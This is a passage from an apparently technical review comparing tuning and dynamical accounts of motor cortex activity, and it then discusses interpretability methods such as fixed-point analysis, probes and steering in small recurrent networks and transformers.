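A decoder built on this idea estimated how quickly the activity moved along a known path. Its predictions of how long the neural activity for a reach would last were off by an average of 9.5% in primary motor cortex and 7.2% in the neighbouring premotor cortex. The error was up to a hundred times larger when the known path came from movement in a different direction.

If this view is right, a linear probe applied to a single moment can't reliably recover speed. Suppose the activity moves around the circle $(\cos\omega t, \sin\omega t)$, with $\omega = 2$ per second for a slow movement and 4 for a fast one. Both movements pass through the point $(1, 0)$. A tenth of a second later, the second coordinate is 0.20 for the slow movement and 0.39 for the fast one, so comparing the two moments gives the speed. But on the opposite side of the circle, the second coordinate changes by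 the same amounts in the opposite direction. A fixed weighted sum of the coordinates at the two moments therefore averages to zero over a full turn, whatever the speed, so the probe has to combine them nonlinearly to recover speed.

Saxena and colleagues, by contrast, found that pedalling speed has its own axis in motor cortex, though that axis accounted for less than 5% of the variance. The components that Colins Rodriguez and colleagues associated with duration accounted for 3.5%. Both studies therefore found that speed has a small effect on the path, but the researchers disagree about whether that effect matters for controlling the movement. Colins Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the cortex might handle repeated pedalling and single reaches differently. They also found little effect when they compared reaches by maximum speed, but the two groups averaged only 14 and 19 centimetres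 per second, so a wider range of speeds might reveal a larger effect.

The result also makes it less clear that preparation sets up the whole movement. The path for a given direction begins before the arm moves and is nearly the same at every speed, so something other than the starting state could determine how fast the arm moves.

Colins Rodriguez and colleagues simulated a recurrent network of 200 units. Changing how an input signal was distributed among the units produced different paths, like those for different directions. Changing the time constant, which sets how quickly each unit responds, altered the path's pace but kept its shape. This shows only that it is possible to control the path's shape and pace separately, because the network did not control an arm.

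In a trained controller, the time constant is usually fixed, and adding a vector once would at most move the activity ahead or push it off its path. A constant input might change the pace by making the units less responsive, as Colins Rodriguez and colleagues suggest for the brain. For example, a tanh unit responds to small changes with a slope of 1 when its input is 0, but only 0.42 when its input is 1. Such a steering vector would work by changing the network's dynamics, and it need not point along any direction that encodes speed.

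## Do the dynamics of motor cortex explain more than tuning does?

The representational and dynamical views of motor cortex predict many of the same recordings. A dynamical system that drives smooth movements will contain neurons whose activity correlates with direction and speed. Neurons tuned to a smooth movement will have smooth activity, which is easy to predict from one moment to the next. To tell the two views apart, researchers have to find structure in the activity that tuning can't produce.

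Even if such structure exists, motor cortex may not generate it alone. In *Duration-modulated neural population dynamics in humans during BMI controls*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) test the autonomous version of the dynamical account, in which the input from outside motor cortex, $u(t)$, is negligible once a prepared movement begins, so the starting state determines the activity that follows. On the input-driven account, signals from the senses and other brain areas shape the activity until the movement ends.

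| | Tuning | Autonomous dynamics | Input-driven dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What sets the activity during a movement | The movement variables, with a delay | The starting state | The current state and continuing input |
| Different movements from one starting state | Possible | Impossible | Possible |
| Cutting off input during a movement | No clear prediction | The movement continues | The movement fails |
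| Running a natural activity pattern backwards | Easy, unless each neuron has a fixed delay | Very hard | Possible if the input is strong enough |

### Rotations in neurons that only follow the movement

The activity of Churchland and colleagues' simulated neurons followed the movement but did not rotate consistently. However, their simulation left out differences in the delay between firing and movement, which varies by tens of milliseconds across real neurons. Michaels, Dann and Scherberger (2016), in *Neural Population Dynamics during Reaching Are Better Explained by a Dynamical System*, included these differences in a simulation of reaches in 13 directions. Each of their 200 neurons had the same bell-shaped response, scaled by its cosine tuning and shifted by its own delay. The neurons had no connections to each other.

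This population's activity rotated about as clearly as activity in motor cortex does. A fit that allowed only rotation explained 79% as much of the change in activity as an unrestricted linear fit, compared with 77% in recordings from a monkey. The rotations strengthened quickly once the delays varied by more than the width of a neuron's response.

Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings of rotation*, re-examined Churchland's own data and proposed a related explanation. Rotations can appear whenever neurons fire one after another, like a wave travelling through the population. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets and modelling*, work out the mathematics. In the simplest case, each neuron's activity correlates only with that of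 its immediate neighbours in the sequence. For $N$ neurons, the two main directions that principal component analysis finds then give neuron $l$ the weights

$$\sin\frac{\pi l}{N+1} \quad\text{and}\quad \sin\frac{2\pi l}{N+1},$$

up to a constant. With seven neurons, and counting only the neuron that is at its peak, the activity passes through these points:

| Neuron at its peak | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
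|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Second coordinate | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 |

The point moves up, to the right, down and back, turning clockwise all the way, although no neuron influences another.

A wave can also make different reaches seem to obey a common rule. Suppose the same wave has strength 0.5 in one reach, 0.75 in another and 1 in a third. The jPCA method subtracts the average over reaches, which leaves strengths of −0.25, 0 and 0.25. The weakest and strongest reaches then start on opposite sides of the origin, and both turn clockwise. They look like one dynamical system released from two starting states, but they differ only in how strongly the neurons fired.

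Kuzmina and colleagues found waves in all 59 recordings they analysed from five data sets, but their evidence for a common wave is weaker than this suggests. They fitted a separate bell curve to each neuron in each kind of movement, so a good fit shows only that a response has one main hump. The neurons could still fire in a different order from one movement to another. Sorting neurons by peak time also makes almost any set of humps look like a wave. The waves also appeared in recordings without clear rotations, so a wave is not enough to make the activity for different movements rotate together. Kuzmina and colleagues conclude that this shared rotation depends on how much the activity varies between movements compared with within each one.

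A dynamical system could cause the wave. The circuits that drive a locust's wings, for example, activate their neurons in a fixed order. Kuzmina and colleagues present the wave as a description of the data, not as a theory of how motor cortex produces movement. They also found the rotations with a measure that doesn't use jPCA, so the rotations are not an artefact of that method.

### Comparing recordings with null data

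These simulations show that rotation means little without a null model, a procedure for generating data that have a recording's simpler properties but lack the structure in question. If the null data rotate just as strongly, the rotation in the recording is not evidence of anything beyond those simpler properties.

Churchland and colleagues had used shuffled data as controls, but Michaels and colleagues found that ordinary shuffling destroyed the rotations in both tuned and dynamical simulations, so it couldn't be used to tell them apart. They designed a different shuffle, which first swaps responses between reaches, separately for each neuron, so that a neuron's response to a leftward reach might replace its response to a rightward one. It then makes thousands of further swaps, keeping only those that bring the correlations between neurons closer to their original values, until they match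 to within 95%.

In a dynamical system, the starting state of the whole population determines its later activity, so combining the activity of neurons from different reaches should weaken the rotation. If the rotation comes only from delays between neurons, it should remain, because each neuron keeps its own timing.

| Population | Rotation-only fit relative to unrestricted fit | Share of shuffled data sets that rotated more strongly |
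|---|---|---|
| Tuned to velocity, varied delays | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Also tuned to position, acceleration and jerk | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| Simulated oscillators | 0.97 | below 0.001 |
| Trained recurrent network | 0.74 | below 0.001 |
| Recorded motor cortex | 0.77 | below 0.001 |

This is good evidence that the recordings contain more than cosine tuning and delays, but weaker evidence against tuning in general, because adding more movement variables brought the simulated neurons much closer to the usual threshold of 0.05. The test can also miss a real dynamical system, because swapping reaches would not disrupt oscillations that had the same phase in every reach. Michaels and colleagues therefore recommend the test only as an additional control.

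Kuzmina and colleagues object that shuffling simply adds variation within each condition, which is bound to blur a rotation. This is a reasonable criticism of ordinary shuffling, but it is less convincing here because the same careful shuffle left the rotations of the tuned neurons intact.

Elsayed and Cunningham (2017) generated random data instead of shuffling real responses. They treated a recording as a block of numbers arranged by neuron, condition and time. Li's commentary on their paper, *In search of real dynamical behavior of neural circuits*, lists the simpler features they considered: the tuning of single neurons, the correlation of firing rates over time, and the correlations between neurons. The random data keep these three features but are otherwise as random as possible. According to Kuzmina and colleagues, the method confirmed that the dynamical structure was not a by-product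 of simpler features.

Data generated this way still show some rotation. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* applied the method to a simulated arm controller. A rotation-only fit had an $R^2$ of 0.55 for the controller and a median $R^2$ of 0.27 for the null data, so smoothness and tuning alone can produce a fit about half as good.

In the same study, neural rotations also stopped passing the test when the researchers kept only as many neurons as there were muscle or movement signals. The lack of rotation that Churchland and colleagues found in muscle recordings, in contrast to motor cortex, may therefore partly reflect how few muscles there are to record. Michaels and colleagues found that their test generally needed more than 30 neurons and more than 8 kinds of reach, but Kuzmina and colleagues note that studies in this area most often use 8 conditions.

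Even routine processing can change the result. Kuzmina and colleagues report that in one set of recordings from somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and limb position, rotations appeared or not depending on whether spikes were smoothed over 10 or 20 milliseconds. Mark Humphries argues that seemingly harmless choices in dimension reduction, the step that compresses activity into a few coordinates, can make either of two opposing views of neural activity appear correct.

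### A test that doesn't look for rotation

*Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* compares the accounts by how simply they can describe the whole block of data. If neurons reflect a few outside variables $m_k$, then

$$r_n(c,t) = \sum_k b_{nk}\,m_k(c,t),$$

where $n$ is the neuron, $c$ the condition and $t$ the time. Every neuron is a mixture of the same few patterns, so the data are simple across neurons. If the population follows linear autonomous dynamics with the matrix $A$, then

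$$r(c,t) = e^{At}\,r(c,0).$$

The matrix $e^{At}$ is the same for every movement, and only the starting state differs. Each movement is therefore a mixture of a few patterns, one for each dimension in which the starting states vary, which makes the data simple across conditions.

All the recordings from visual cortex were simplest across neurons, and all those from motor cortex were simplest across conditions. Among existing models of motor cortex, only dynamical ones matched the recordings.

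Unlike jPCA, this comparison can favour either account, which makes its result more persuasive. But it doesn't rule out neurons with delays. In Michaels and colleagues' tuned population, the direction $\theta_c$ of a reach affects neuron $n$ only through the factor

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 + \cos\theta_c\cos\theta_n + \sin\theta_c\sin\theta_n\bigr),$$

where $\theta_n$ is the neuron's preferred direction. All 13 reaches are therefore mixtures of just three patterns. The neurons need many more, because each has its own timing. This population would also be simplest across conditions, even though it has no dynamics of its own.

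### A dynamical network with tuned units

To be the better explanation, dynamics must also account for the tuning that physiologists have measured since the 1960s. Michaels and colleagues trained a recurrent network of 200 units to make the same 13 reaches. Its inputs were the sine and cosine of the target's angle and a signal to hold still, and its outputs were the two components of hand velocity. It received no feedback about the movement.

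The units looked much like recorded neurons. A cosine model of velocity tuning explained 63% of the variation in their activity on average, and a population vector predicted the direction of the reach well. Yet the units' preferred directions changed rapidly once the movement began. Fitting the cosine model also gave a wide range of delays across units, similar to those of real neurons, although the network contained no fixed delays. Dynamics could therefore produce the delays that allow tuned neurons to show activity resembling rotations.

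This result counts against treating each neuron as representing a fixed direction, but not against linear readout. The network's output is a weighted sum of its units by design, so a linear probe can recover velocity throughout the movement even as individual units change their preferred directions. Training also penalised complicated paths through activation space, which may have encouraged the network's simple rotations.

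Athalye, Khanna and colleagues studied neural dynamics in monkeys that moved a cursor through a brain-machine interface (*Invariant neural dynamics drive commands to control different movements*, 2023). Because the decoder was known exactly, they could identify when a monkey issued the same command during different movements. The activity behind that command differed between movements, which a fixed code for commands would not explain. A single dynamical rule predicted these differences and the part of the activity that produced the next command. Their model also used feedback, and the dynamics reduced the input needed to control the cursor. These results support a rule that holds across movements, but not the stronger claim that motor cortex runs without input.

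### Rotations that depend on the arm

A population can follow a consistent rule even if its neurons have no effect on each other. Suppose two unconnected units receive feedback from a mass of 1 kilogram. One fires in proportion to its position $p$, with $r_1 = \omega p$, and the other in proportion to its velocity, with $r_2 = \dot{p}$. If the command is the force $-\omega r_1$, the mass oscillates like a weight on a spring, and

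$$\dot{r}_1 = \omega r_2, \qquad \dot{r}_2 = -\omega r_1.$$

This is the rotation that jPCA is designed to find. The two units' present activity predicts what comes next, but the rule for predicting it depends on the mass, and the activity would stop changing immediately if the feedback were held at its current value. A researcher who recorded only the two units might wrongly conclude that connections between them generate the movement.

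*Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* tests this idea with a more realistic model. Kalidindi, Cross and colleagues (2021) trained networks to control a simulated arm with two joints and six muscles. The networks received joint angles, joint velocities and muscle activity with a delay of 50 milliseconds. In one task, they had to return the arm to its original position after a push moved it about 3 centimetres. Activity in the network's output layer rotated in two planes, at 2.0 and 0.7 cycles per second, which together captured 60% of the variance. The sensory feedback rotated too, but the muscle activity did not.

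The researchers also trained networks without recurrent connections, and their activity also rotated. In monkeys doing similar tasks, they found rotations in somatosensory and parietal cortex as well as motor cortex. Rotation is therefore not a reliable sign of a self-contained pattern generator. But because the researchers removed the recurrent connections before training, a network trained with them may still rely on them. Measuring how much would require removing them after training.

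Supporters of autonomous dynamics can point to the timing of the recordings. Michaels and colleagues analysed the period from 50 milliseconds before to 150 milliseconds after neural activity began to change. This change typically begins 100 to 200 milliseconds before the arm moves, so little feedback from the moving arm could have reached the cortex during the period they analysed. Feedback therefore probably doesn't explain the rotations in that period, though input from other brain areas still might.

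### Interfering with the activity

Recordings alone can't show whether motor cortex generates a pattern or receives it, because its activity may be the same in both cases. Sauerbrei and colleagues (2020) silenced the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex, in mice that were reaching for food. This disrupted cortical activity and limb movement at every stage of the reach. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* cites the experiment as evidence that input from the thalamus is essential for carrying out movements.

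If motor cortex were fully autonomous, the reach should have continued without input from the thalamus. However, silencing an input doesn't show what it contributes. The thalamus might supply the changing pattern, or just a steady drive that cortical neurons need to work normally. Sauerbrei and colleagues' recordings suggested that thalamic input and the cortex's own state jointly shape cortical activity, since both helped predict how it would change.

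A team from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tested the dynamical view by challenging monkeys to depart from the natural sequences of activity in motor cortex, and even to produce a sequence in reverse (*Dynamical constraints on neural population activity*, 2025). The team used a brain-machine interface, in which experimenters decide how neural activity moves the cursor, so they can reward a monkey only if its activity follows a chosen path. Orsborn's commentary, *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained* (2025), summarises the finding as showing that these patterns cannot change rapidly.

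The rotation example shows why reversal would be hard. If the natural dynamics are $\dot{x} = Mx$, going backwards along the same path at the same pace requires $\dot{x} = -Mx$. The input must therefore be

$$u = -2Mx,$$

which first cancels the circuit's own drive and then adds an equally strong one in the opposite direction. Holding the activity still takes only half as much input, $u = -Mx$.

Carnegie Mellon University describes the experiment as a causal test. It is stronger evidence than another recording of natural reaches, because the monkeys had a reason to produce different activity. But the experimenters changed the task, not the circuit. If another brain area generated the sequence and motor cortex only followed it, the monkeys might fail in the same way. Tuned neurons with fixed delays would also fire in a fixed order. The experiment shows that the sequences are hard to change,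 but it doesn't identify which connections are responsible.

### Grasping and longer movements

The case for autonomous dynamics comes mostly from fast, practised arm movements. In *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp*, Suresh, Goodman and colleagues (2020) studied monkeys that kept their arms still while a robot brought objects towards their hands. They analysed neural activity only before contact, as the monkeys shaped their hands to fit 35 combinations of object and orientation, and compared it with recordings from other monkeys making reaches.

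Rotations were weak or absent during grasping, and even an unrestricted linear rule predicted changes in activity much less well than it did during reaching. During reaching, activity in motor cortex was also much less tangled than the movement of the arm, but during grasping it was at least as tangled as the movement of the hand. Its tangling during grasping was about the same as that of somatosensory cortex, which mainly responds to input.

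Suresh and colleagues then used LFADS, a method that learns nonlinear dynamics from recordings and uses them to estimate firing rates more accurately. This raised the $R^2$ of decoded movement from 0.57 to 0.93 for reaching but made little difference for grasping. Grasping is therefore less likely to have ordinary nonlinear dynamics that the linear methods missed. But the comparison was uneven, because they used 37 neurons to decode 2 movement variables in each reaching monkey and 22 or 29 in the grasping monkeys. They also acknowledge that dynamics might appear in a much higher-dimensional space than they could measure. By Kuzmina and colleagues' measure, neural activity also rotated moderately in two recordings made during grasping.

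Yin and colleagues tested longer movements in two people with paralysed hands, who moved a cursor by attempting to move a thumb or finger. When the cursor responded strongly, it reached its target in 0.43 seconds on average for one participant and 0.79 for the other. When it responded weakly, the same distance took about 2 seconds. The activity changed quickly at the start of both kinds of movement. Its speed through activation space then fell by about 92% and stayed close to its level between trials, although the cursor was still moving. The researchers could still decode the target's direction from activity in the last 300 milliseconds, so the participants were not idle.

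Activity in the two conditions started out similar but diverged later. For a given target, only about 5% of neurons fired significantly differently in the later phase, but more than 40% did so for at least one target. Yin and colleagues conclude that motor cortex receives continuing input. They got similar results from one participant when the cursor's responsiveness changed unpredictably between trials, and when the targets were at different distances instead.

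The unpredictable version is especially hard to explain with a starting state alone, because the participant couldn't know in advance how long a movement would take, so the preparation couldn't specify when to stop. The motor system needed some signal that the cursor had reached its target. The targets at different distances also test the autonomous account, because the participant could see how far the cursor had to go. Under that account, near and far targets should have different starting states, but the activity began in much the same place for both.

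A defender of the autonomous account could reply that moving a cursor through the interface differs from moving an arm. The decoder turns neural activity into cursor velocity, so constant activity is enough to keep the cursor moving. An arm needs a changing sequence of muscle commands to speed up and then stop. The computer also partly assisted the fast movements, and neither participant received normal sensation from the hand. The study shows that motor cortex can hold a steady command when the task requires one, which doesn't rule out autonomous dynamics during a half-second reach.

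A nonlinear system could also slow down in one part of activation space without any input. To test this, Yin and colleagues fitted models that switch between several linear rules. Two rules were enough, one for the initial burst and one for the steady phase. Adding more did not produce consistent results. They note that this result doesn't exclude every nonlinear autonomous system.

### Which questions are still open

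Yin and colleagues suggest that activity can take any path between its usual patterns. This seems to conflict with the monkeys' difficulty in reversing a sequence. The two results are compatible if inputs can slow or hold the activity but can't easily drive it backwards. In the linear example, holding takes half as much input as reversing, but nobody has shown that this explains the difference between the experiments. It is also unclear whether the monkeys could have learned to reverse the sequence with more practice.

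Whether a system is autonomous also depends on where we draw its boundary. The two units in the example above are autonomous only if the system includes the mass. Similarly, motor cortex might depend on constant exchanges with the thalamus, while the two areas together could generate a reach with little further input. Recordings from motor cortex alone can't show whether it generates the reach by itself or together with the thalamus, so researchers would have to interrupt specific connections at specific moments and compare the effects.

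The evidence against simple tuning is stronger than the evidence for autonomous dynamics. Several tests show that activity during reaching has more structure than cosine tuning explains, but richer tuning combined with varied delays could still account for some of that extra structure. None of these tests shows that motor cortex lacks information about movement variables.

Some experiments that are difficult in an animal are easy in an artificial controller. A researcher can freeze its observations halfway through a movement, remove its recurrent connections after training, or start it in any state. If its activity keeps rotating while the observations stay fixed, the network itself produces the rotation. If the activity settles immediately, the rotation depended on changes in the observations.

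## Which description recovers the mechanism in small networks

Researchers can inspect and alter every part of a small network that stores a few bits, repeats a list or predicts the motion of a weight on a spring. They can therefore check what different methods of analysis find and miss, although these networks are much simpler than a robot policy.

### Fixed-point analysis

The standard method for recurrent networks looks for states in which the activity stops changing. Sussillo and Barak (2012) set it out in *Opening the Black Box*. Let $x$ be the activity of all the units, and let $\dot{x} = F(x)$ be the rule by which it changes. The first step is to define

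$$q(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert F(x) \rVert^2,$$

which is half the squared speed of the activity and is zero only at a fixed point. The researcher runs the network on its task and picks some of the states it passes through. An optimiser then adjusts each state, leaving the weights alone, until $q$ is as small as possible. Simply letting the network settle would find only the stable fixed points, but this search also finds unstable ones, which activity normally moves away from.

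The second step is to linearise the rule. A small displacement $\delta$ from a fixed point changes at the rate $\dot{\delta} = J\delta$, where the matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of $F$ at that point. The third step is to calculate the eigenvalues of $J$, each of which corresponds to a particular pattern of displacement. The displacement fades if the real part of the eigenvalue is negative, grows if it is positive and persists if it is close to zero. The size of the imaginary part gives the rate at which the activity rotates.

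Sussillo and Barak illustrate the search with a system of two variables:

$$\dot{x}_1 = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = x_1/2 - x_2.$$

It has fixed points at $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(-1, -0.5)$. At the origin,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0.5 & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues of about 0.37 and −1.37. A displacement along $(1, 0.37)$ grows and one along $(1, -1.37)$ fades, so the origin is a saddle, which activity approaches from some directions and leaves along others. At the other two points, both eigenvalues are −1. These points are attractors, and activity that leaves the saddle ends up at one of them.

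The Hartman–Grobman theorem justifies the linear step. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (2021) explains that a nonlinear system behaves qualitatively like its linear version near a fixed point, as long as no eigenvalue has a real part of exactly zero. The theorem therefore doesn't fully cover networks that store a continuous quantity, because they need eigenvalues close to zero, but this does not seem to have caused much trouble in practice.

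### A three-bit memory

Sussillo and Barak trained a network of 1,000 units to store three bits. Each of its three inputs was usually zero but occasionally pulsed briefly to +1 or −1. The matching output had to hold the sign of that input's latest pulse, regardless of the other two inputs. They searched for fixed points from 600 starting states and found 26. Eight were attractors, one for each combination of bits. Sixteen were saddles with one unstable direction, and the other two had four unstable directions and no obvious function.

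Varying the size of a pulse that flips one bit tested whether the network used the saddles. Larger pulses brought the activity closer to a saddle before it fell back, and a large enough pulse sent it to the other attractor. Nobody had designed the network to work this way. Some pairs of attractors had more than one saddle between them.

A correct list of features for this network would contain only three directions, one for each bit. A linear probe could read every bit because the outputs are weighted sums of the units' activity. But the same list would also fit a network that gradually forgot the bits. The attractors explain why the memory lasts, and the saddles explain how strong a pulse must be to change it.

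They also predict how steering would work. A small vector added once along a bit's direction should fade as the activity returns to its attractor, but one large enough to carry the state past the boundary at the saddle should flip the bit permanently. An experimenter who tried only small vectors might conclude that the direction has no lasting effect.

In other networks, feature directions and dynamics lead to the same prediction. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) applied fixed-point analysis to language networks and found a line attractor, a row of nearly fixed points. If a vector pushes the activity along such a line, the activity stays at its new position. *Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) uses the same procedure to identify slow directions that can accumulate inputs and hold the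 total.

Sussillo and Barak studied a network of 100 units that averaged the last two pulses it received. The network stored the two values on a plane of slow points, where its activity barely changed. To test this account, they replaced the network with linear systems, always using the one for the nearest slow point. When a new pulse arrived, the replacement stored its value with a mean squared error of 0.0067 relative to the original network, and moved the previous pulse's value into the slot for the older pulse with an error of 0.074. The slow points and their linear systems were therefore enough to reproduce most of the computation.

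### How a constant input sets the pace

Another of their networks, closer to a motor controller, had 200 units and produced a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, chosen by a constant input. For each input, the network had a fixed point in the middle of the loop that its activity followed. Two directions around that point were unstable, and the imaginary part of their eigenvalues closely matched the output frequency.

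This is an example of speed as the pace of neural activity, which Colins Rodriguez and colleagues proposed for motor cortex. The input sets the pace by changing the rule that the activity follows. A probe might also find the frequency, since the fixed points for different inputs lie in different places, but that would not explain why a shift in position makes the rhythm faster.

To calculate the fixed points, the researcher must hold the input constant. A robot's observations change throughout a movement, so the fixed points change too. Sussillo and Barak also deliberately chose simple tasks, and left open whether the method would work on problems with many more dimensions.

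### Order stored as size

Fixed points describe how a network's activity changes over time, but not how a single state encodes a list of items. Csordas, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied that encoding in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained gated recurrent networks, which control how much of each new input enters the state, to read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30 and repeat them in order. While repeating the list, the network received each of its own outputs as its next input.

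The researchers first expected each position in the list to have its own subspace. To test this, they ran a trained network on two lists, replaced the value in one position's subspace in the first run with the value from the second, and checked whether the network repeated the first list with only that position's token changed to match the second. They then tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. Neither test worked on the smallest networks, even though these networks repeated 95 to 97% of lists perfectly.

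In these networks, the gates closed gradually over the list, so each token entered the state at a smaller scale than the one before. Suppose token A has the direction (1, 0) and token B (0, 1), and the second token is stored at 0.4 times the scale of the first.

| List | Stored state |
|---|---|
| A, A | (1.4, 0) |
| A, B | (1, 0.4) |
| B, A | (0.4, 1) |
| B, B | (0, 1.4) |

The four states lie on a straight line in this order. A linear probe can find the first token by cutting the line in the middle. The second token alternates between A and B along the line, so no single cut can identify it. The network produces the first token, subtracts it, and reads the second from what is left. Csordas and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network removes one layer at a time.

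An added vector can still edit the list. If the second token is B, adding (0.4, −0.4) changes it to A. If the first token is B, adding (1, −1) changes it to A. Both vectors have the same direction, so only their length determines which position changes. Csordas and colleagues used the same kind of edit on the trained networks, with a learned vector for each token and a learned scale for each position.

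| Units | Swap one position's subspace | Swap subspaces for pairs | Add a scaled token vector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% | 1% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% | 1% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% | 31% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% | 89% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% | 97% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 99% |

The linear code returned as the networks grew, first for pairs and then for single positions. Small networks benefit from avoiding it because a separate direction for every combination of token and position would take about 300 directions, while storing order as magnitude takes only 30.

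The results also depended on whether the network received its own outputs while repeating the list. When Csordas and colleagues trained 64-unit networks without this feedback, a linear probe was right 89% of the time instead of 1%, and swapping pairs worked 95% of the time. From 128 units upwards, swapping single positions worked perfectly. Without feedback, the network cannot remove the layers one by one, so it has to store the list in a form it can read directly.

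In the table, adding scaled token vectors also worked in the largest networks, even though they had a separate subspace for each position. Csordas and colleagues suggest that this edit was flexible enough to imitate the larger networks' gates. A successful intervention can therefore fit more than one description of the same network.

These results are another counterexample to the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, but they apply to a narrow kind of task. Peeling off layers works only if the network needs the items in a fixed order. A robot controller receives feedback about its own actions, which is one condition for this code, but it usually needs all its joint angles at once.

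### Finding a method of calculation

Probes can do more than locate variables if the researcher already has some idea of how the network might work. In *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024) trained 25 small transformers, with one to five layers and 2 to 32 units per layer, on a weight oscillating on a spring without friction. Given the position $x$ and velocity $v$ at a series of times, the model had to predict the next pair. With $\omega$ as the natural frequency, the physics is

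$$\frac{d}{dt}\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix} = A\begin{pmatrix} x \\ v \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -\omega^2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

They compared three textbook ways to calculate the state after a time step $\Delta t$. A linear multistep method combines several past states and their rates of change. A Taylor expansion adds up powers of $A\Delta t$ applied to the latest state. The third method multiplies the latest state by the matrix exponential $e^{A\Delta t}$, which gives the exact answer for a step of any length.

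A third-order Taylor expansion becomes inaccurate over long steps. If $\omega = 1$ and the weight starts at rest at $x = 1$, its true position after 0.5 seconds is 0.878, and the expansion gives 0.875. After 3 seconds the true position is −0.99, but the expansion gives −3.5. The training data included steps as long as a full oscillation.

Each method uses a different intermediate matrix, so the researchers looked for each matrix in the activations. They also fitted reverse probes, which predict the activations from the matrix.

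| Test | Linear multistep | Taylor expansion | Matrix exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probe score ($R^2$) | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.84 |
| Correlation between probe score and model performance | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Largest share of a layer's variance explained | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Models that still beat guessing after the intervention | 11 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 18 of 25 |

For the intervention in the last row, they replaced a layer's activations with the reverse probe's prediction, which kept only the information in the matrix. Errors were about ten times smaller with the matrix exponential than with the other methods. They then changed $\Delta t$ or $\omega$, recalculated the matrix and inserted the corresponding activations. The model's predictions changed as if the data had come from a different oscillator.

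The other two methods also scored above zero, but the three matrices are closely related, so a probe for one partly detects the others. When Kantamneni and colleagues generated artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone, the probe scores for the other methods were close to those in the real models. They conclude that the transformers probably use the matrix exponential, perhaps together with some other method.

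Position and velocity are inputs to these models, so finding them in their activations would have revealed little. The informative feature was the rule for getting from one state to the next, which the activations stored as a set of numbers. In this case, the linear representation was also a description of the dynamics.

The result did not extend well to a spring with friction, where the matrix exponential explained at most 16% of a layer's variance and the researchers report no successful intervention. They tested only three known methods, so a network that used a different one would score poorly on all of them.

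### Accurate orbits without the force law

A model can predict motion well without having learned the law behind it. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on ten million simulated solar systems. The transformer predicted the planets' positions with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, including in systems it had not seen.

They then trained the model further on a small number of examples of the gravitational force on each planet. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should have needed little help, since the force follows directly from the masses and the distance:

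$$F \propto \frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}.$$

The model's predictions of the force were poor. The researchers also used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions for each of five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, such as $F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, and three of them did not include the distance. The same search recovered Newton's law each time from a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

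Vafa and colleagues argue that ordinary probes can't determine what a model has learned, because several different descriptions of the world may be readable from the same activations. They instead test what the model learns easily, by training it on many small invented tasks in which the right answer depends only on the physical state. They then check whether it gives similar answers for orbits in similar states. The orbit model often gave different answers for such orbits.

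The force test may be harder than it looks, because the orbit of a light planet hardly depends on the planet's own mass. Positions alone therefore contain almost no information about that mass, which is part of the force formula. This might explain some of the error, but not why some of the recovered formulas leave out distance. Those formulas are also an unreliable guide to the model's method, since a search applied to poor predictions can return almost any formula.

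The results for orbits and springs are compatible. A network could calculate every next state exactly with a matrix exponential without representing the force on the spring, because the prediction doesn't require the force. Similarly, a robot policy might move objects successfully without representing friction or mass in a form that carries over to a new task.

Vafa and colleagues also compared types of network on a simpler problem, a walker on a line with two to five positions. The transformer learned the positions less well than the recurrent networks and the state-space models, a newer family that also carries a state from step to step. One measure scored how consistently a network gave the same answer when the walker was in the same place, with 1 as a perfect score. With five positions, the transformer scored 0.48, two state-space models and a basic recurrent network scored 0.57 to 0.62,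 and a gated recurrent network scored 0.78. All of them predicted legal moves every time. In Othello, however, the transformer scored highest of the five on the same measure, so a recurrent design is not always better at tracking the state.

### Training, bodies and brain recordings

The way a network learns can also change its dynamics, even when the task stays the same. In *Brain-like neural dynamics for behavioral control develop through reinforcement learning*, Codol and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent networks to move a simulated primate arm with realistic mechanics. Some networks used supervised learning, which corrects a network using the error in its output, and others used reinforcement learning, which only rewards good results. The researchers compared both groups with recordings from the motor cortex of monkeys making the same movements.

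Only the networks trained by reinforcement learning matched the monkeys' neural activity in how its patterns were arranged and how they changed over time. The match depended on the simulated arm having the right biomechanical properties. Unlike the supervised networks, these networks also adapted much as the monkeys did when their movements were disturbed.

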